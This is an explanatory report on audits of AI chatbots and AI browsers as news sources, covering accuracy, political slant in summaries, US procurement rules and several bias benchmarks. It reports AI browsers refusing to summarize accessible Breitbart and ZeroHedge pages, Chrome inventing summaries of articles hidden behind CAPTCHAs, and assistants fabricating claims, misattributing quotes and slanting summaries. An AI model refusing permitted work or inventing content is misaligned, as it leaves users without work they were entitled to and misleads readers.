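The BBC had done a smaller version of the study six months earlier, and comparing its own results from the two rounds suggests improvement. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, which is probably too large a change to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The questions and some of the products also changed between rounds (the BBC tested the business version of ChatGPT the first time and the free version the second), so the comparison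 doesn't isolate improvements in the models.

The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 it was still citing the October figures at a UN meeting in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the models it had tested were more than a year old.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a different test, in February 2026. Six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages, and four of them got more than 90% right. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 or 17% when the researchers removed the answer options on a smaller set of questions. When they added subtle false premises to questions, chatbots that had scored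 88% to 96% got only 19% to 70% right. Most errors came from failing to find the right source, and chatbots that found it usually answered correctly.

These scores aren't comparable with the EBU's, because a multiple-choice test can show that an assistant knows where the second round of peace talks took place, but not whether it describes the talks impartially. An answer can include the right fact and still omit a viewpoint or misattribute an opinion.

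### Broadcasters as judges of their own journalism

The broadcasters were evaluating products that use their work and compete with them for audiences. In the report and press release, the EBU calls for better attribution, more control over how AI companies use news content, and regulatory action. A high error rate strengthens its case. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services both took part, was suing OpenAI at the time.

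Their involvement also had an advantage, because a journalist at ZDF is well placed to notice that a quotation attributed to ZDF doesn't exist, while an outsider who can't read the original language would miss it. The organizers concealed which assistant had written each answer, so journalists couldn't easily favor one company over another. But the journalists knew that all the answers came from AI, so concealing the names couldn't remove a general tendency to be strict with AI companies.

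Conflicts of interest matter most for judgments that outsiders can't easily check. Anyone can check whether a link works or a quotation is exact, but it's more debatable whether an answer gave enough context or cited an appropriate source. CBC, for instance, thought that assistants should use public broadcasters and other news media directly instead of Wikipedia, which often draws on them. That might be good advice, but it also sends readers to CBC.

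The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. For editorializing, the range was 2% to 15%. Each broadcaster's set contained only about 120 answers, but if the true rate of significant problems were 45% everywhere, chance would rarely produce a result below 36% or above 54%. So either the assistants performed differently in different languages or some journalists were stricter than others. The EBU gave everyone the same instructions and examples, and each broadcaster reviewed the significant problems its journalists had reported. However, the report doesn't say how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating.

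The report also had no human comparison. It acknowledges that all news organizations make some of the errors it looked for, although they have procedures to correct them. A stronger study would mix the AI answers with short explainers by journalists, remove anything that identifies the author, and have each text rated by two broadcasters other than its source. If the human texts had significant problems 10% of the time and the AI answers 45%, the difference would be much more informative than the 45% alone. If raters from different countries disagreed mainly about context and editorializing, that would suggest they had different ideas of what is due.

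### Rules for different kinds of questions

*NewsBench* comes closer to a test of due impartiality. It scores AI news answers for neutrality as well as for their sources. Senior journalists, policy experts and former officials developed its neutrality standards, which vary with the type of question. If a user asks for an argument for one side, the assistant should provide it. If a question contains a false or loaded premise, the assistant should correct it without overcorrecting. If a question is about values, the assistant should give a balanced answer.

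Two or more experts independently applied these rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on whether individual factual claims were true was only 0.39. They often disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" had openly criticized the UN Security Council. So with detailed rules, neutrality isn't necessarily harder to judge consistently than accuracy.

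Agreement doesn't show that the rules are right, and *NewsBench* acknowledges that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. Outsiders can't fully examine the rules, because the complete decision procedure is proprietary. Ofcom, by contrast, publishes its code and rulings, so a broadcaster that loses a case can at least see how the regulator interpreted "due".

In May 2026, AI judges trained to apply the experts' standards passed 83% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for neutrality, 82% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 75% of GPT-5.5's and 70% of Grok 4.3's. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate, with no false claims in 91% of its answers, compared with 59% for Claude. A model can therefore be more accurate than a rival but less neutral, which is why Ofcom's code requires both due accuracy and due impartiality.

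## Audits of political slant in AI news summaries

Two audits from 2026 measure which political side AI news summaries favor, which the broadcasters' study did not. One examines browser tools that summarize the article a reader has open. The other examines summaries that combine several outlets' reports on the same event.

### How the browser audit worked

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. They chose 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right, and sampled 1,000 political articles from each, published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened every article in every browser, requested the standard summary and saved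 it. Each request began a new conversation so that earlier articles couldn't affect the result. Removing very short articles, video pages and articles that any browser had failed to summarize left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

The researchers had also considered two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages. Comet, for example, cited the user's or organization's settings, although the Breitbart articles were accessible. The study doesn't establish the cause; the sites or the browser companies could have blocked the summaries. The audit's percentages leave out these refusals, which could be a form of bias.

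### Scoring slant with a language model

GPT-5.2 rated each article and each summary on a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right). It also rated each text's stance toward each party as negative, neutral or positive. For the left–right rating, the researchers told it to judge the author's framing, tone and word choice, and to ignore views the author quotes, paraphrases or describes.

The instruction to count paraphrases of other people's views as neutral makes sense for a news article, because a reporter who quotes a senator isn't endorsing the senator. But it can miss slant that a summary keeps. Suppose a columnist writes that a tariff is a disaster, and the browser's summary says, "The columnist argues that the tariff is a disaster." That summary should count as neutral, even though it repeats the opinion. Some of the slant that the audit recorded as removed may therefore still be there,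 attributed to its source. Attribution helps readers see whose opinion it is, but it doesn't tone the opinion down.

To check the ratings, two people labeled 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on 80% of the left–right ratings, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (79%). It agreed with the same person on 92% of the ratings of stance toward Democrats and 82% of those toward Republicans.

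That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the texts were neutral. In the full audit, a mix of one article to three summaries would be about two-thirds neutral, so a scorer that always answered "center" would be right about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a statistic that weights rare and common ratings equally, although most of its disagreements with the human were by one step on the scale.

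In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the harder task of classifying 12,000 articles as left, center or right. The articles were divided equally among the three categories according to labels from AllSides, so guessing would get a third of them right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 48%, and GPT-5 did almost as well. The commercial models all put too many articles in the center. The labels may account for some of the errors, since an article's slant isn't always visible in its text.

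The browser audit could overstate the loss of slant if GPT-5.2 tends to label a text "center" when it contains few clues. A summary is shorter than the article and contains fewer clues, so it could be scored as more neutral even when it is just as slanted, sentence for sentence. The researchers could test this by also scoring passages of each article that are as long as its summaries. If the passages score as more neutral than the full articles, length explains part of the effect.

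### What the browsers removed and added

On average across the browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% received neutral summaries and 5.3% received slanted ones. The study's 2.6% rate of introduced slant appears to be the average for each direction. In a typical browser, about 1,650 articles lost some slant and about 440 neutral ones gained some.

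Random scoring errors would also make some articles' slant seem to change. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rates an article as slanted and then correctly rates its summary as neutral, the audit records a reduction that never happened. But if the scorer were equally error-prone on articles and summaries, errors alone would move about as many articles toward a slant as away from one. Far more moved away, so the browsers probably do reduce slant. Still, about 70% of slanted articles kept all of their slant when summarized.

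The browsers' summaries also toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. They reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced it in their summaries of 11.7% of those that did not. The added fear often came from leaving out qualifications, which can make a claim sound stronger even without loaded words. An MSNBC article, for instance, had 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive promised "DOGE dividend" checks, with calculations and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened with the blunt statement that the checks almost certainly wouldn't happen.

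The overall averages combine opposite patterns on particular topics. On immigration, the browsers moved 36% of right-leaning articles toward neutral and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the figures were 33% for right-leaning articles and 45% for left-leaning ones.

The outlet may also influence the summary. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The models might associate Fox News with conservative opinions and write accordingly. But scoring errors could produce the same pattern, because a Fox News article that GPT-5.2 mistakenly rated as neutral probably leaned right, and so would an accurate summary of it. Researchers could test whether the outlet matters by putting the same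 article on test pages under different outlets' names.

### The difference between the parties

The browsers toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. There was almost no such difference for Democrats.

| Articles that received a more neutral summary | Average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican (835 articles) | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
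| Anti-Republican (4,203) | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Pro-Democratic (752) | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic (2,136) | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

On average, the browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats, and softened criticism of Republicans less often.

Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles with their 60 summaries and concluded that the way the articles were written explains at least part of this. Praise often consists of flattering emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be what an article is about. That alone would produce a similar gap for Democrats, so they add that criticism of Democrats is more often a side theme in an article that favors Republicans, and summaries may drop side themes. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, while 14% of the anti-Republican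 articles were also pro-Democratic.

It is possible to check how much these overlaps could explain. Let *x* be the share of purely critical articles that the browsers tone down, and *y* the share for articles that criticize one party and favor the other. If both shares were the same for the two parties, the averages in the table would require

0.73*x* + 0.27*y* = 0.333 for criticism of Democrats

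0.86*x* + 0.14*y* = 0.226 for criticism of Republicans

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.11 and *y* ≈ 0.93, which means the browsers would have to soften the criticism in 93% of the mixed articles but only 11% of the others. A difference that large is hard to believe, since no rate in the table exceeds 53%. The overlaps probably explain some of the gap between the parties, but not most of it.

A better test would swap the party labels in articles about invented politicians and compare the summaries.

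Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. In Chrome and Comet, the rates for the two sides were within two percentage points of each other. All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the articles can't explain the differences between browsers. The same model scored all the summaries, so a flaw in the scoring wouldn't easily explain why only Edge had a large gap.

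The wording of the summaries supports this. When Comet wrote that an article argues it is misleading to blame Trump for something, Edge wrote that the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible". Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that Edge may be biased toward toning down pro-Republican content. Their evidence is good, though it doesn't show that Microsoft intended this.

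### Why the browsers look more accurate than the assistants

To measure accuracy, the audit used GPT-5.5 to split each summary into sentences that make sense on their own and compare each one with the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. Accuracy was almost the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-5.5's labels matched human ones for 94% of 880 sentences, so the accuracy results are more reliable than the slant ratings.

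Those 880 sentences came from 90 summaries, and 163 of the sentences had some inaccuracy. The most common kind was an attribution error (51 cases), such as merging what two people said into one statement by both. Nine sentences contained entirely made-up claims, each in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one. Some of the smaller errors could matter politically. One article said that Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with Nikki Haley, his rival for the Republican nomination, but the summary said he had made none.

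These results look much better than those of the broadcasters, who found at least one problem in 81% of AI answers. Part of the difference comes from counting sentences instead of whole answers. When whole summaries are counted, 58% of Comet's, 75% of Edge's and 88% of Chrome's had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support, though many of these problems were trivial.

The tasks also differ. A browser already has the article it summarizes, whereas an assistant answering a question about the news has to find and choose suitable pages and credit each claim to the right one. Sourcing was the assistants' most common serious problem, and it hardly arises when there is only one article to summarize. The browser audit also tested newer models and used software instead of journalists to judge the summaries, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to the easier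 task.

Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary even when the article was hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors. The researchers discarded more than 600 Chrome summaries because the screen showed a CAPTCHA.

### From counting tweets to rating sentences

Researchers measured the fairness of summaries before large language models wrote them. They usually graded summarization software by comparing its output with summaries written by people, but *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) points out that this does not measure fairness. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, studied programs that summarize a set of tweets by selecting some of them. They asked whether a summary represented groups equally or in proportion to their share of the tweets. They also applied a looser rule from US employment policy, which counts a group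 as underrepresented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. One program chose 34 of 1,309 pro-Republican tweets about the 2016 election (2.6%) and 13 of 658 pro-Democratic ones (2.0%). The second rate is 76% of the first, so the program failed. Seven of the eight programs failed this rule for at least one group.

These counts are exact because every tweet in the summary belongs to one group. A language model writes new sentences that may draw on several sources, so a researcher has to estimate which side each sentence represents.

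In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) audited AI news summaries using FairNews, their dataset of 742 articles about 181 events. At least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning outlet covered each event, and each article's political label comes from its publisher's AllSides rating. Thirteen models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families summarized the events, and software scored the summaries on five measures.

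Neutralization is the share of sentences with a neutral tone:

neutralization = neutral sentences / all sentences

Equal fairness is the gap between the most and least represented political leanings. If *l*, *c* and *r* are the shares of the summary that the software classifies as left, center and right, then

equal fairness gap = max(*l*, *c*, *r*) − min(*l*, *c*, *r*)

Ratio fairness compares the summary with the mix of articles that went into it. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share from left to center counts as one step, and moving it from left to right counts as two. If *l*₀ and *r*₀ are the left and right shares of the source articles, this comes to

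ratio fairness distance = |*l* − *l*₀| + |*r* − *r*₀|

(For this measure, *l* and *r* are the classifier's confidence scores for the whole summary, not counts of sentences.)

Entity coverage is the share of named people, places and organizations that the summary keeps:

entity coverage = names in both the sources and the summary / names in the sources

Entity sentiment looks at the two most frequent names in an event. If *n* and *p* are the shares of the summary's sentences that are negative and positive toward a name, and *n*₀ and *p*₀ are the shares in the sources, then

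entity sentiment distance = |*n* − *n*₀| + |*p* − *p*₀|

A low score is better for the two fairness measures and entity sentiment, and a high score is better for the other two.

In one example, the input represented three political leanings equally, but the summary was 15% left, 20% center and 65% right. Its equal fairness gap is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, and its ratio fairness distance is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. The summary kept 8 of the 74 names, or 11%. The share of sentences that were negative about Robert Mueller, who was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, rose from 5% to 67%, a distance of 0.62.

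### Mid-sized models and missing centrists

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi conclude that mid-sized models consistently did better than the largest ones. Their raw scores support this more strongly for some model families than for others.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Neutral sentences | Equal fairness gap | Ratio fairness distance | Names kept | Entity sentiment distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
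| Gemma 3 (12) | 49% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 10% | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 45% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 9% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 44% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 8% | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 42% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 41% | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9% | 0.282 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 53% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 8% | 0.297 |

The mid-sized Llama scores better than the largest Llama on all five measures, and the mid-sized Gemma scores better than the largest Gemma on four, but each of the two Qwen models does better on some measures. Many of the differences are tiny. On entity sentiment, the two Gemma models are 0.009 apart, while the smaller one's score varied by 0.017 when the researchers changed the order of the articles. The results show that a larger model isn't automatically fairer. They may not apply to current commercial assistants, because all 13 models tested are open models from 2024 and 2025.

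The study also found that when the input was split equally between left, center and right, only 4% to 22% of the content in the models' summaries was centrist. Most summaries leaned right, especially those from the larger Gemma models, while those from the smallest Qwen model leaned left. Using 20,344 articles on five issues, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) had found a consistent pro-Democratic lean in several well-known models, strongest on gun control and healthcare.

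The FairNews study takes the share of each political leaning in the source articles from publishers' ratings, but uses a classifier to measure those shares in the summaries. If the classifier rarely labels text "center", even a word-for-word copy of three balanced articles would seem to have lost its centrist content. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring articles and summaries with the same tool, and rated most browser summaries as neutral. The two studies' results may reflect opposite biases in their scoring tools as much as the summaries themselves. Before concluding that the models drop centrist views, one would need to run the FairNews classifier on the source articles to see how much of the apparent loss is real.

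The researchers then tried to make the summaries fairer with four prompts, which told the models to avoid political bias, act as an unbiased summarizer, follow guidelines for representing several viewpoints, or take account of each publisher's leaning. They also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of the family's summaries. Some of these methods improved the balance between left and right for some models. Summaries from every family kept fewer names when the prompts asked for fairness, and none of the methods changed entity sentiment much.

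The researchers suspect that models encode sentiment too deeply for prompts to change it. A simpler explanation is that the instructions conflict. The prompt about publishers' leanings included instructions to preserve each article's sentiment toward people without softening it and to use a neutral tone when possible. The instructions for choosing the fairest summary also listed both requirements.

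The measure may also be too crude to show improvement. If a summary mentions someone in only three sentences, a single negative one changes the negative share by a third, which is about the average distance the models scored. The classification can be wrong too. One of the study's examples includes "Giuliani criticises the judge's decision" among the sentences that put Rudy Giuliani, then Trump's lawyer, in a negative context, even though he is the one criticising.

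### Neutral tone or faithfulness

Suppose a ten-sentence newspaper article covers a transport minister's handling of a rail strike. Six sentences attack her as cowardly and incompetent, and four report the facts neutrally. A browser has to reduce the article to five sentences.

Suppose every sentence is about the minister and the software classifies all of them correctly. The summarizer could include no hostile sentences, writing for example that the minister met union leaders on Tuesday and that the talks ended without a deal, or it could keep the article's proportions, with three hostile sentences and two neutral ones.

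| Summary | Hostile sentences | Neutralization | Entity sentiment distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral in tone | 0 of 5 | 100% | 0.6 |
| In between | 2 of 5 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Faithful to the article | 3 of 5 | 40% | 0 |

A summary can score perfectly on both measures only if the article isn't hostile. If a share *h* of the article is hostile and a share *s* of the summary is, neutralization is 1 − *s* and the sentiment distance is |*h* − *s*|. A perfect score requires *s* = 0 on the first measure and *s* = *h* on the second. As long as the summary is no more hostile than the article, every gain in neutral tone reduces faithfulness by the same amount.

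In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that a summary should be faithful to the author's perspective, because changing it misinforms readers. In their tests of six older systems, the summary's political leaning differed from the article's more than half the time. They built a system that repeatedly checks the leaning of a draft and steers it back toward the article's. It preserved the leaning in about 55% of cases, better than most of its competitors.

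That low figure may be due as much to the scoring as to the summaries. The same software rated 57% to 61% of the reference summaries in two standard news datasets as changing the article's leaning too. People may slant summaries that often, or the software may not reliably recognize the same leaning in a much shorter text. Kennedy and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked models for faithful summaries. Their AI judge gave no more than 44% of these the same label as the source article, but none of the models they tested, including the judge, had classified more than 48% of the original articles correctly.

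The better kind of summary depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to read the article needs to know that it is an attack on the minister. A calm summary would misrepresent it and make a partisan newspaper look more impartial than it is. Someone who wants to know what happened in the strike has less use for the insults. The browser's default button gives both readers the same summary. Xia and colleagues write that less partisan, less angry news might reduce hostility between the parties, but that tone also conveys how important journalists think an event is and makes their biases easier to see.

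Attribution can reduce the conflict. The summary could begin with "The newspaper accuses the minister of cowardice and incompetence over the rail strike" before giving the facts. This shows readers how hostile the article is without being hostile itself. But it only works if the attribution is correct, and attribution errors were the most common errors in the browser audit.

Automated scorers may rate such a sentence differently. Under the browser audit's instructions, it should count as neutral because the summary only paraphrases the newspaper's opinion. A classifier that detects negative sentiment toward the minister would probably count it as hostile. The same change could therefore improve a company's score on one audit and worsen it on another.

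Another option with several sources is to keep their perspectives apart. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) defines a task in which a model summarizes each political side separately, so it doesn't have to combine an attack with a defense. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a system that writes one summary for each side of a topic and a third that merges them. It notes that no established benchmark tests whether summaries of several perspectives preserve each side's stance. Its own scores from the writing tool Grammarly measure only fluency.

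People could judge the summaries more directly than sentiment software does. An auditor could show one group of readers the article about the minister and another group only the summary, then ask both how hostile the newspaper is toward her. Similar answers would mean the summary is faithful to the article's stance. The auditor could also ask the second group whether the summary itself takes a side. A summary with good attribution should do well on both tests. The two summaries at the extremes of the table would each fail one.

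## US procurement rules and tests of chatbots with mirrored questions

An auditor can check a news summary against the original article, but there is usually no such source to check when a user asks an AI assistant to defend a healthcare plan or give a view on the death penalty. Some tests therefore compare a model's answers to mirrored questions, two prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. Others ask one question and check whether the answer covers both sides. US government rules for buying AI now mention such tests but don't set a passing score.

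### What the executive order forbids

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

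The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images, which the order attributes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

In Patten's terms, the restriction on developers concerns their aims. If a model leans left only because of the text it learned from, nobody has intentionally encoded that leaning, although the model might still fail the requirement to be a neutral tool. The exception for judgments that users can see is broad. Gab, a right-wing social media site, advertises its Arya model as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Since users can read this, Gab could argue that it complies. The order directs officials to let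 vendors be transparent by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

The order covers only what the government buys, and states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. A rule that also covered the private market would face the First Amendment protection for curation that limited the FTC in the Apple News dispute.

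### From the memorandum to a contract

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. It repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". For every language model, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

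An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results and methods of bias tests. The memorandum mentions pairs of prompts on political topics only as an example of a bias test, and doesn't specify the topics, the grader or a passing score. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

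The Department of Energy went further in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a May 8, 2026 letter to its contracting officers. The letter contains a contract clause under which an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause covers a model's behavior whatever its developer intended, so a lean that came from the training data could be a breach. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs "where feasible", and check every year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense or risk losing payment or the contract.

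The clause doesn't define "systematically", so a contractor whose model treats 94% of prompt pairs evenly can't tell whether it complies. Taken literally, the ban on disfavoring any viewpoint would also protect false ones, which conflicts with the clause's accuracy requirement.

The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. This concern has some weight because the standard is vague, which gives vendors a reason to please the officials who will apply it. But the budget office mostly requires paperwork, and a vendor can hand over its system prompt without changing any answers.

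### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the most direct test with mirrored questions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined 150 political topics with nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence, to produce 1,350 pairs of prompts. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

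Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence of the two answers in each pair. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair scores low. Two completely one-sided essays can count as even-handed if they are equally good. The other two measures are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses to answer.

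Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%.

The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's app, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can change the results appreciably. Gemini still scored highest, but people who use GPT-5 through ChatGPT may get more even-handed answers than the model gave in this test, where it scored 89%.

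In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on a broad group of safety tests, including tests for bias.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A month before Anthropic, OpenAI published a test of its own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged versions from each side. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for:

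- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one; and
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Neutrality here means that a model's reasoning, coverage and facts stay the same however slanted the prompt is. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

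Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This may reflect the wording, because the paired prompts aren't exact mirror images. On immigration, the liberal prompt demands an explanation of a current policy, asking why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, whereas the conservative one proposes a new policy, asking why the country doesn't use the military to make its borders safer.

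OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including answers about cooking and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of political responses were biased.

The test leaves out web search because separate systems find and select the sources. A model could do well on the test and still base its answers on the partisan news sites that NewsGuard found in chatbots' election answers.

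### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test from June 2026 whose results were much less favorable to OpenAI. The Post asked six models more than two dozen policy questions developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both, which counted as balanced.

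The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It favored abolishing the electoral college and introducing single-payer health care. The share of purely left-leaning answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the remaining 93%.

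These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would put Claude and Grok one answer apart. The larger gaps are more reliable. The Post asked each question five times, and the balance of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results, and Google said the same of Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context, which is a reasonable objection to treating the scores as typical of everyday use. But Gemini managed to fit both sides into 30 words, so balance is possible within the limit. The limit mainly shows what a model includes when it can't include everything, and a curating system must also choose what to include when it writes a short summary.

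### The Swedish election study

Before Sweden's election on September 13, 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026) tested six models on the kind of writing users request. They took most of their 107 political issues from popular Swedish questionnaires that match voters with parties. They combined each issue with 77 tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post, and wrote a neutral version of each request, one in favor and one against. That made 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 in total.

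Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six categories: entirely for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral or balanced, mostly against, entirely against, or a refusal. With neutral wording, GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok 4.3 did so on only 9, and on 50 issues most of its texts were entirely for the proposal. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue.

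This doesn't mean that the models favor most policies, because even the prompts that count as neutral contain the proposal. The study's example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues for the euro is doing what the user asked. The list also includes proposals from both left and right, such as a wealth tax and lower income taxes, so a tendency to agree with proposals doesn't show a political leaning.

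To compare models, the researchers scored texts from 2 (entirely for) to −2 (entirely against) and averaged them, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely for, one mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its score was

(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 ≈ −0.46

The other five models averaged 0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored 1.92 and the others averaged 0.79. Grok's responses therefore favored the conservative side of both opposing proposals. The other models tended to support whatever the prompt proposed, which looks more like compliance than ideology. Grok also wrote more supportively than the others about deporting people for minor offenses and banning burqas in public.

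The study then compared the scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The measure also favors parties with mild positions, because party answers count as 2, 1, −1 or −2 and a perfectly balanced model scores 0. Such a model is always closer to a party that somewhat agrees than to one that completely agrees. If a model writes as neutrally as GPT, its closeness to the Social Democrats may show only that the party avoids strong answers.

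Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models don't support any party. Danish researchers found more of a pattern when they had chatbots recommend parties to fictitious voters, a task that forces the model to choose, whereas an essay can present both sides. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and that some models rarely or never made certain large parties their first choice.

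### Why the tests disagree

The three tests that compare companies rank them very differently.

| Company | Anthropic: pairs treated evenly | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Bruinsma and colleagues: issues with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 of 107 (GPT Chat Latest) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 31 of 107 (Sonnet 4.6) |
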